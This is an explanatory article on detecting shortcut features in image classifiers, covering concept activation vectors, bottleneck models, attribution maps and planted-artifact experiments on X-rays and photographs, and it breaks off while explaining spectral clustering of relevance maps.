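# Finding shortcuts in trained models when no predefined concept names them

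## How concept tests work and why they need the concept in advance

In machine learning, a shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid basis for the task and may not predict the label elsewhere. Many of the known cases come from medical imaging. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on finding shortcuts in medical images, mentions chest drains that stand in for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with such a drain) and hip-fracture labels that the identity of the scanner predicted perfectly. A model that relies on the drain does well on test images from the same source but badly on untreated patients, who matter most.

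Most image classifiers are neural networks that turn an image into a prediction through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of unlabeled numbers, called its activations. Concept tests are one way to relate these numbers to named concepts. A concept is a property that people can name and illustrate with examples, such as "hospital tag" or "bone spur". A concept test uses those examples to check whether a model encodes the concept or relies on it. The finite list of concepts that an audit tests is its concept set.

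Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe a good running example. An engineer receives a trained network that detects knee arthritis from X-rays and will soon be used in a hospital. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag, a bit of text in the image. To extend their example, suppose the tag belongs to a referral hospital that sees most of the severe cases, so the tag and severe arthritis mostly occur together in the training data. That connection disappears at a hospital without the tag.

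The engineer can find out how radiologists judge arthritis. They look for narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone), among other signs. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used 36,369 knee X-rays for which radiologists had recorded 18 such features, none of them a hospital tag. They kept ten as concepts and dropped eight, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training images. So even a careful clinical concept set depends on what someone annotated and how often it appeared.

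### Testing with concept activation vectors

The best-known concept test is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to measure how often moving a model's internal activations toward a concept raises a class's score.

Suppose the engineer wants to test for the concept of bone spurs. She collects a set of X-rays that show them and a second set that does not (Kim and colleagues use random images). She picks a layer $l$, runs both sets through the network and records the activations $f_l(x)$ for each image $x$. Then she fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups of activations. The concept vector $v_C^l$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing to the bone-spur side.

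Next she takes images of one class $k$, here "severe arthritis", and computes how the class score changes when the activations move a tiny distance along the concept vector. If $h_{l,k}$ is the part of the network that turns the activations of layer $l$ into the score of class $k$, this directional derivative is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l .$$

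The TCAV score is the fraction of images in the class, $X_k$, for which the derivative is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\left[ S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0 \right] .$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of images in the class, and the bracket equals 1 if an image's derivative is positive and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose a layer has three units, and the average activations are $(4, 5, 1)$ for X-rays with bone spurs and $(1, 1, 1)$ for X-rays without them. If both groups scatter evenly around their averages, the best separating plane is perpendicular to the difference between the averages, $(3, 4, 0)$. Dividing this difference by its length, 5, gives the concept vector $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The third component is zero because the third unit responds to the hospital tag, which is equally common in both groups.

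The table shows four X-rays of severe arthritis. For each one, it lists the gradient of the class score, the derivative along the bone-spur vector, and the derivative along $(0, 0, 1)$, the vector that a test for the tag would have produced.

| X-ray | Gradient | Along bone spur | Along tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 9) | 2.0 | 9 |
| B | (1, −2, 8) | −1.0 | 8 |
| C | (3, −1, 9) | 1.0 | 9 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5, 7) | 0.7 | 7 |
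| TCAV score | | 0.75 | 1.00 |

For X-ray A the sum is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 + 9 \times 0 = 2.0$. Three of the four derivatives are positive, which gives bone spurs a score of 0.75. The score counts the signs of the derivatives and ignores their sizes, though Kim and colleagues note that it could be defined differently. In this example, the class score is several times more sensitive to the tag than to bone spurs, yet their scores of 1.00 and 0.75 are close.

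Any set of images, even a random set, produces a vector. In the three-unit example, a random direction with a large positive third component would also score 1.00, and its opposite would score 0. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and accept a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5.

TCAV works when the analyst supplies the right concept. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often a random word replaced the correct one. To establish what each network used, they tested it on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely followed this ground truth. But the researchers knew to test for captions because they had added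 them themselves.

### Five plausible scores

The engineer tests five clinical concepts against the class "severe arthritis". Her results (the numbers are invented) are 0.88 for narrowing on the inner side of the joint, 0.71 for narrowing on the outer side, 0.75 for bone spurs on the femur, 0.79 for bone spurs on the tibia and 0.66 for sclerosis of the tibia. All five pass the t-test. A radiologist would find nothing odd in these results, but the three-unit network above produces its 0.75 while responding far more strongly to the tag.

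These five scores give no sign of a sixth concept. Each TCAV test runs independently, as Adebayo and colleagues stress, so the scores don't have to add up to a total, and there is no unexplained remainder that might make the engineer suspicious. To find the tag, she would have to think of it and test it against the class it goes with. When Adebayo and colleagues planted tags in real X-rays, the scores for clinical concepts did not reveal them.

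The missing test would have taken little work. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine to test whether a network's representation of a dumbbell includes arms. An earlier visualisation of a neuron had already shown a dumbbell with an arm holding it, and they used TCAV to quantify that observation. TCAV has the advantage that the concept can be chosen after the network is trained, but someone still has to think of it before an audit can test for it.

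One practical problem with testing hundreds of concepts is that long explanations are harder for people to use. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues asked 125 people to work with explanations of different lengths. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when the explanation had 8 concepts, and 57% when it had 32. Most preferred no more than 32. An engineer with software to sort the scores could handle a longer list, but it would still contain only the concepts people had put on it.

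### Probes, bottlenecks and heatmaps

A linear probe uses only the first half of TCAV, a linear classifier that predicts a named concept from a layer's activations. If the probe does well on new images, the network encodes the concept, meaning that someone can read information about it from the activations. This does not show that the network relies on the concept, which would mean that changing the concept changes the network's predictions. A probe might tell left knees from right knees almost perfectly in a network whose grades do not depend on the side.

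Koh and colleagues describe a general problem with reading concepts out of finished networks. Even if a combination of neurons predicts "narrow joint space" well, it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only this concept changes, which makes it hard to check whether the concept affects the grade. TCAV gives more direct evidence of reliance than a probe does, because its derivative measures how the output responds to a small change in the activations along the concept's direction. But that change is made to the activations rather than to an X-ray, and the result is evidence about bone spurs only to the extent that the direction represents bone spurs and nothing else.

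Koh and colleagues build the concept list into the network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the listed concepts and then computes the grade from those predictions alone. A radiologist can correct a wrong concept value and see how the grade changes. In simulations, correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. This method needs the list even earlier than TCAV does, because training requires a label for every concept on every image.

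A bottleneck sometimes helps keep out a shortcut that is not among its concepts, but it can still let the tag through. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own kind of background in the training pictures and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test pictures, and the best bottleneck models misclassified 48%. They attribute the improvement to the fact that many species share a concept like "black wing", so the concept appeared against many backgrounds in training. The knee example lacks this protection because severe arthritis goes with both bone spurs and the tag, so the part of the network that predicts bone spurs can use the tag.

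Information about the grade can also leak through a concept's own slot in the bottleneck. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee models with only one concept in the bottleneck and compared them with a predictor that received the radiologists' true value for that concept. The predictor's error on the grade was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Bottleneck models that learned concept and grade jointly had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, which they could not have achieved with the concept alone. The concept's slot holds a continuous number, and joint training had encoded further information about the grade in it. Models that learned the two stages independently had errors close to the predictor's, so the problem depends on the training method and not on bottlenecks as such.

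Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, regard this leakage as the most fundamental drawback of models that learn from labelled concepts. Other models in their survey learn concepts without labels, so they need no list, but people must then work out what each learned concept is.

Attribution maps need no list either. They are heatmaps that score each pixel's contribution to a prediction. If the engineer looks at the map for an X-ray with a tag, the tag may light up, and she may learn something she did not ask about. That depends on her choosing an X-ray with a tag and reading the map correctly, which can be hard. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people attribution maps from the caption experiment and asked how important the image and the caption had been to the network. People correctly identified which had mattered more 52% of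 the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

A heatmap also shows which region a network relies on, but not which feature in that region. *Mask of Truth*, which reports experiments on eye photographs, warns that a network may focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature there. This matters little when the shortcut is a tag in the corner of an X-ray. But if the shortcut is a difference in exposure that covers the whole joint, a heatmap centred on the joint would look reassuring even though the network was using the exposure.

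### When a concept vector holds more than its name

Whether the bone-spur vector represents bone spurs depends on the images used to compute it, called the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed vectors for 32 concepts in one scene classifier, once with images from the ADE20k dataset and once with images from Pascal. Both sets of vectors picked out their concepts reasonably well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For "rock" it was slightly negative. A vector's label evidently does little to identify which of many possible directions it has.

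Now suppose the engineer's bone-spur examples come mainly from the referral hospital, so most of them carry the tag. Their average in the three-unit layer moves from $(4, 5, 1)$ to $(4, 5, 4.75)$. The difference from the other group becomes $(3, 4, 3.75)$, and the concept vector becomes $(0.48, 0.64, 0.6)$. The derivatives along this vector for X-rays A to D are all positive (7.0, 4.0, 6.2 and about 4.8), so the score for "bone spur" rises from 0.75 to 1.00. A network that ignored bone spurs, with a gradient of $(0, 0, 8)$ on every image, would also score 1.00. The engineer would mistake the tag's influence for sound clinical behaviour.

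Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call such vectors entangled and give a definition. The vector $v_{c_1}$ for concept $c_1$ is entangled with concept $c_2$ if

$$a_{c_2}^{+} \cdot v_{c_1} > a_{c_2}^{-} \cdot v_{c_1}$$

for all activations $a_{c_2}^{+}$ of images with $c_2$ and $a_{c_2}^{-}$ of images without it. In words, the vector for the first concept also sorts images by the second. The condition is strict, since one exception breaks it; partial overlap is enough to distort a score.

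They showed the effect with synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes, in which they controlled which colours, textures and shapes appeared together. One class was "striped triangles", regardless of colour. In one version of the data, only triangles could be red. The network trained on that version got a high TCAV score for "red", but it probably wasn't using the colour, because it classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. The entanglement of red with triangles had raised a false alarm. In the engineer's case, entanglement produces a score that looks the same but gives false reassurance.

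Nicolson and colleagues recommend two checks: comparing the vectors of related concepts with each other, and running TCAV in several layers. The first catches entanglement only between concepts on the list, so the engineer would not find the tag by comparing her five clinical vectors. The second can be inconclusive. They tested a melanoma classifier for a ruler in the photograph, a plausible shortcut identified beforehand. TCAV indicated in one layer that a ruler made a malignant verdict more likely, and in a later layer that a ruler made it less likely. The concept vectors in the two layers were nearly equally accurate, and they drew no conclusion about the ruler.

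### Four steps of detection

Detecting a shortcut that nobody has named takes several steps, and methods differ in which ones they cover. The engineer can flag a problem without any concept, for example when accuracy drops at a second hospital. She then isolates the feature, perhaps as a group of X-rays that the network handles alike or as one direction in the activations. Next she names the feature by saying what it is. To confirm it, she covers the tag on some X-rays, pastes it onto others, and checks whether the predictions change. TCAV and linear probes start from a name, so they can help check a suspicion, but the engineer doesn't have one yet.

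Work on knee X-rays shows how far apart these steps can be. The hospital system Dartmouth Health describes work by Schilling, Hill and colleagues on networks that seemed to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient drinks beer. Knees do not show that, so the result was itself a warning sign. The team could name some likely causes, such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Attempts to remove these biases were only marginally successful because the networks learned other hidden patterns instead. A network could also learn to predict the year in which the X-ray was taken.

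## An experiment with artifacts planted in X-rays and dog photographs

Nobody could list everything the beer-predicting networks had picked up from a knee X-ray, so real shortcuts are a poor test of detection methods. If a method finds nothing, it may have missed a shortcut, or there may have been none to find. Adebayo and colleagues therefore planted the shortcuts themselves. They wanted to resolve a conflict in earlier work. Researchers had used explanations to expose faulty networks, including one that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but users in other studies struggled to spot such faults. Adebayo and colleagues suspected that the successes depended on knowing what to look for.

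### Networks with a known fault

The researchers chose three tasks: placing a child's hand X-ray in one of five age groups, grading arthritis in a knee X-ray from 0 to 4, and telling ten dog breeds apart. The training sets contained 12,282 hand X-rays and 5,778 knee X-rays. For each condition, they trained five networks from different random starts, using either a small six-layer design or ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

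The artifacts were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blur applied to the background. Each artifact was paired with a single class, such as "pre-puberty" for the hand X-rays and grade 2 for the knee X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues call the tag and the stripes visible and the blur non-visible, because a viewer is unlikely to notice it.

A network may ignore an artifact in its training data, so they measured reliance directly with what they call the spurious score. Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the class that the network predicts for a clean image $x$, let $x + c$ be the same image with artifact $c$ added, and let $j$ be the class that the artifact went with in training. The score is

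$$\text{SC}_{c,j} = P\left(\hat{y}(x + c) = j \;\middle|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\right).$$

Suppose a network places 200 clean X-rays in age groups other than "pre-puberty", and pasting the tag onto them moves 180 into that group. Its score is then 180/200, or 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the artifacts, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every artifact and every class.

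These thresholds exclude all the networks in between, so the experiment covers only shortcuts that nearly determine the prediction on their own. A shortcut that changes the prediction only in close cases would presumably be harder to find.

### Where the attribution maps pointed

Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of attribution map. The plain gradient measures how much the class score responds to a small change in each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients sums it along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop discards negative gradients as it works back through the layers.

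To compare maps they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), on which identical images score 1. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They computed three measures:

- Known-signal detection takes a faulty network and an image with the artifact, and compares the map with an ideal map that marks only the artifact. A high score is good.
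- Cause for concern compares the maps of a faulty and a normal network on an image *without* the artifact. This is the engineer's situation if none of the X-rays she looks at has a tag. If the score is high, the faulty network's maps look normal and give her no warning.
- False alarm compares the two networks' maps on an image *with* the artifact. If the score is high, she may reject a sound network. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map.

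The table gives the average scores for the hand X-rays.

| Artifact and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, normal network against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
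| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps marked tags fairly well when the image contained one. They did badly on blur even when the analyst knew about it, with known-signal scores of at most 0.35 on all three tasks.

However, a highlighted tag is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maps of normal networks highlighted it too. On hand X-rays, the faulty networks' maps were closer to the ideal map than the normal networks' maps, but only by 0.09 to 0.21. On dog photographs, the average difference was about 0.02, and for the plain gradient it was reversed. Networks that ignored the tag produced maps closer to one highlighting only the tag (0.76) than networks that relied on it (0.71).

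The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues take them as evidence that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. Yet three of the four scores for hand X-rays lie between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on their own scale. So the faulty networks' maps differed from the normal ones, even on X-rays with no tag. Only Guided Backprop scored high, possibly because methods of its type barely respond to the parameters in a network's upper layers, as earlier work had found.

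These differences would not help the engineer much, because she has one network and no normal counterpart to compare it with. They may also have nothing to do with the tag, since two normal networks trained from different random starts could easily produce maps that differ as much. Adebayo and colleagues could have measured this with their five networks per condition, but their tables don't include that baseline. Without it, we can't tell from the scores whether the maps carry any trace of an unseen tag.

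### TCAV with and without the right concept

For TCAV, Adebayo and colleagues used the hand and dog tasks. The clinical concepts for the hand were three rows of finger joints, the two bones of the forearm, and the wrist. A radiologist marked these regions, and each concept had 325 example images. For dogs, the concepts included floppy ears, erect ears, head type and colour. The researchers then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with a significance level of 0.05, to check whether the scores of different networks could have come from the same distribution.

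When given the artifact as a concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When given only the ordinary concepts, it found no significant difference between faulty and normal networks for any of the artifacts. It raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps, giving no sign that normal networks relied on the artifacts.

The networks responded to blur even though the test failed to detect it, since adding blur changed more than 85% of the relevant predictions. One possible reason for the failure is that blur has no fixed appearance. A tag or a stripe adds the same high-contrast pattern to every image, and a single direction in the activations can represent that well. Blur removes detail from whatever is in the background, so its effect on the activations may vary too much for one direction to capture. Another possible reason is that TCAV considers only a tiny step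 along the direction, while a network might respond only to strong blur. Adebayo and colleagues do not test either explanation.

It is less surprising that the clinical concepts did not reveal the shortcut. A network that recognises "pre-puberty" by the tag still needs finger joints and wrists to separate the other four age groups, so it should still learn them. A network can also rely strongly on a tag without any change in the scores of other concepts, as in the three-unit network.

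Still, failing to find a difference does not show that the two networks are the same, only that the clinical scores gave no obvious warning. If each set held only six numbers, one per clinical concept, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would reject at the 0.05 level only if the cumulative distributions differed by at least five sixths at some point, so it could miss a moderate shift in every score. And if the scores are pooled across concepts, the test ignores which concept each score belongs to, so two networks that differed only in having their "wrist" and "finger joints" scores swapped would look identical.

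Adebayo and colleagues also tested ACE, which does not need a predefined list of concepts. It cuts images into segments and uses groups of similar segments as concepts for TCAV. This can work only if the segmentation separates the artifact from the rest of the image, which it did for the tag in 25% of the examples. It was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Ranking the training images

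Another way to explain a prediction is to ask which training images influenced it most. For a test image $x_t$ and a training image $x_i$, the influence on the test loss is

$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It estimates how the loss on $x_t$ would change if $x_i$ had slightly more weight in training. The calculation is expensive and can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues applied it to simpler linear models trained to imitate them. The outputs of the imitations had a correlation of 0.87 with the originals.

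With this method, the engineer could pick an X-ray with a tag and notice that the training images ranked most influential all have tags too. In the experiment, tagged images did rise in the ranking when the network relied on the tag. But on images without the artifact, the rankings of faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. The engineer would therefore have to choose a tagged X-ray, which she has no reason to do unless she already suspects the tag.

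A common quality check would even mislead her. It measures the fraction of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image, on the assumption that a sound network learns about pre-puberty hands from other pre-puberty hands. But every tagged training image is in the pre-puberty class, so reliance on the tag raises this fraction. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the check could give people false confidence in a faulty network.

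### Two hundred people rate the networks

Similarity scores cannot show what people would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 participants. Each judged dog-breed classifiers with the help of SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible artifacts and told the other group (the blinded one) nothing. Participants then said whether they would recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

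| Explanation | Blinded, normal network | Blinded, faulty network | Informed, normal network | Informed, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no blinded group clearly rejected the faulty networks, and that among the informed participants only those with TCAV did. The medians support this, but they also show that explanations had some effect on blinded participants. Those with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty network one point below the normal one, while those without explanations gave both a 4. For TCAV, the gap between the two networks is one point among both blinded and informed participants. The warning seems to have made TCAV users stricter with every network, which lowered the faulty one's rating from a neutral 3 to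 a 2. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support many further conclusions, and they don't show whether the doubtful participants had found the artifact or just felt uneasy.

The participants were also not typical auditors. Thirty were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. An experienced engineer with a week to study one network might do better.

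Other user studies suggest that explanations alone help little. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* asked 240 people to identify which attributes a network relied on in synthetic images with planted biases. People who compared various inputs with the network's predictions did better than people who received concept-based explanations. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, showed 40 people attribution maps from three face-recognition networks. One network had learned from balanced data, one had seen light-skinned faces only from the front, and one had seen dark-skinned faces only from the front. Participants picked the fair network over the one with the dark-skinned bias 52.8% of the time, which is close to guessing. In the other comparison, they picked the biased network 58.1% of the time.

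### Traces that people cannot see

Explanations could still contain evidence of a shortcut even if people don't notice it. In a direct reply titled *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human user with a second network, which predicts whether an explanation came from a faulty or a normal classifier. The second network's accuracy is the explainer divergence score, where 0.5 is chance.

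The score has a basis in information theory. With equal numbers of faulty and normal classifiers, the lowest average loss that any such detector can reach, in bits, is

$$1 - D_{\text{JS}}(E_{\text{faulty}}, E_{\text{normal}}),$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of explanations. If the distributions are identical, the divergence is 0 and the detector can do no better than chance. Real detectors usually fall short of this optimum, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

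The artifacts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each one, the researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 normal classifiers to recognise simple shapes. The classifiers' explanations were Integrated Gradients maps, influential training images, and the output of a method that extracts concepts from the activations. The detector learned from the explanations of 70 classifiers of each kind and was tested on the remaining 30 of each. The table shows its accuracy on two datasets of synthetic shapes.

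| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All of these are above chance. More surprisingly, the detector also worked on images that had no artifact and came from classes unconnected with it. On 3dshapes, its accuracy on attribution maps of such images was at least 0.98, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the maps that distinguished the two kinds of classifier. This is strong evidence that explanations of clean images can contain traces of a shortcut.

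They also criticise the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. When they replaced the attribution maps with pure noise, the noise scored 0.965 on known-signal detection, where a perfect map scores 1. Adebayo and colleagues had reported values near zero for pairs of random images. The index evidently depends on how the maps are prepared, so a score of 0.37 can mean different things in different experiments.

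But the detector is not much use to the engineer. It learned from 70 classifiers with the same artifact it was tested on, so the engineer would have to suspect a hospital tag before training a detector to find it. Cardozo and colleagues did not test whether a detector trained on stripes would also detect a square. If it did, it could flag a shortcut that nobody had named. The trace may also be a side effect of training on different data, such as weaker gradients throughout a network with an easy way to solve one class. That would be enough for a warning but would not identify the shortcut.

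### Planted artifacts since 2022

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have not overturned the main result, and they make the problem of false alarms look worse.

One advance is a concept test with a remainder. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, consider all the listed concepts together with the correct label, and split the variance of a layer's activations among them. If $\text{Imp}(c_k)$ is the share assigned to item $k$, then

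$$\sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the share that nothing on the list explains. Where two items overlap, the one with the stronger link to the activations gets the shared part. They tested this by inserting the round outline of a microscope lens into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset, and training a network at each of ten rates. At the output, the share of "microscope" among the listed items rose from about 0 to 43%.

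They then audited the network that had never seen the lens in training. As they made the lens and melanoma occur together more often in the *audit* images, a linear probe assigned up to 12% of the importance to the lens. Scores based on concept vectors also stayed high, while ICON assigned the lens less than 1% in the last two layers. So an auditor who collects examples carelessly can cause a false alarm with a concept method too, even though TCAV had passed this test in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues.

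The engineer's separate TCAV scores lacked the remainder. Rane and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates age from brain scans, where 30 concepts and true age together left about 22% of the variance in the prediction unexplained. They take this as a sign that the concept list is inadequate, but it is a weak sign because any imperfect prediction leaves a remainder. This network accounted for 75% of the variation in age, so ordinary errors would produce a remainder of around a quarter. A concept that the network encodes nonlinearly also adds to the remainder. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot identify what is missing.

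*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests whether a drop in the importance of the listed concepts can warn of a shortcut. It adds a block of solid colour, different for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images. As a classifier relies more on the block, the importance of the real concepts should fall. On a dataset of faces, it rose when measured with one existing method, a concept bottleneck fitted after training. The classifier that had seen the block in every training image failed on clean images, and the bottleneck then produced arbitrarily large weights. Even with a method that works as intended, an auditor would need to know how important the concepts should have been.

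Some planted-artifact studies report that attribution works well, but they test it on artifacts whose location the researchers know. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) added tags, bright lines and a slanted obstruction to chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts. They found that two methods could reliably identify faulty behaviour: SHAP, which estimates the contribution of each image region, and Attri-Net, a network that produces its own maps as it predicts. Their main measure was the share of the artifact's pixels that ranked among the top 10% of the map, and they used only images where adding the artifact reversed the prediction. This is a careful test of whether attribution can detect a known artifact, but it does not show that someone who had never heard of the artifact would find it.

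Newer methods have the same limitation. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares the audited network with one trained to predict a sensitive attribute, so someone has to name the attribute first. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines attribution maps with the ranking of training images, and its test for a planted patch uses ship photographs with the patch already pasted on.

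The most damaging result for attribution maps comes from Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, with the watermark on half of each, and with no watermark. The networks from the first condition clearly used the watermark, because their AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it was no longer associated with dogs.

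Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, the marked area received about twice the average importance, regardless of how the network was trained. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, compared with 2% to 3% for whether the network had learned to associate it with dogs. The watermark received the most importance in maps for networks trained without any watermarks. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network.

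They repeated the experiment on images of animals and vehicles, this time using the brightness of the whole image as the shortcut. When brightness no longer matched the class, the AUC of the networks that relied on it fell from 0.97 to 0.64. But for four of the five methods, the importance assigned to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was, and hardly at all on what the network had learned. An engineer could not use these maps to determine whether a network relies on differences in X-ray exposure.

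All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance (2% to 3%) when the network relied on it, which fits the finding by Cardozo and colleagues that a trained detector can extract what people cannot see. To a person looking at a single map, though, a highlighted watermark mostly shows that the picture has a watermark. Clark and colleagues therefore question one of the best-known successes of attribution maps, the discovery that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's mark.

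## Horse photographs and aeroplane borders: clustering a classifier's explanations

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers, one of which had learned to recognise horses by a source tag on some of the photographs. (Clever Hans was a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) The researchers tested both classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse photographs came from a single online archive and carried that archive's tag near the bottom left. The benchmark had been in use for almost a decade before anyone noticed the tags.

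The faulty classifier described small patches of the picture by their edges, summarised these descriptions for the whole picture and for several fixed areas of it, and fed the summaries to a linear classifier. The other model was a deep neural network first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The two had similar average precision on horses, 80.5% for the linear classifier and 81.6% for the network, so the test scores did not reveal the fault.

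The attribution maps did differ. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the output and divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The pixel scores $R_p$ then add up to the model's output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

On tagged photographs, the linear classifier's maps were brightest at the tag, and the network's maps were brightest at the horse and rider.

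A bright tag on a map would be weak evidence on its own, given what Clark and colleagues found about watermarks, but the researchers had other evidence that the linear classifier relied on the tag. When they edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the linear classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the linear classifier changed its answer to "horse". It also recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in photographs with a tag than in those without one.

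### Sorting the maps of a whole class

This discovery depended on someone looking at individual maps, which is slow and can easily miss things. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts all the maps for a class into groups so that a person only has to inspect a few examples from each. The engineer with the arthritis network would no longer need to pick an X-ray with a tag, as long as her collection had enough tagged X-rays to form a group.

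The first step is to compute a relevance map for every image in the class. The second is to shrink the maps to the same size, a 20 by 20 grid, by adding up the relevance in each cell. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.

The third step links each map to its $k$ most similar maps, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of images. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if either of the maps $i$ and $j$ is among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise. If $W$ is the matrix of these weights and $D$ is the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links, the graph Laplacian is

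$$L = D - W.$$

Its eigenvalues show how many groups there are. To see why, give each map $i$ a number $v_i$. Then

$$v^\top L v = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} (v_i - v_j)^2,$$

which is zero only if all linked maps have the same number. If the maps form one connected group, they must all share a single number. If they form two groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, and $L$ has two eigenvalues equal to zero. In general, there are as many zero eigenvalues as separate groups.

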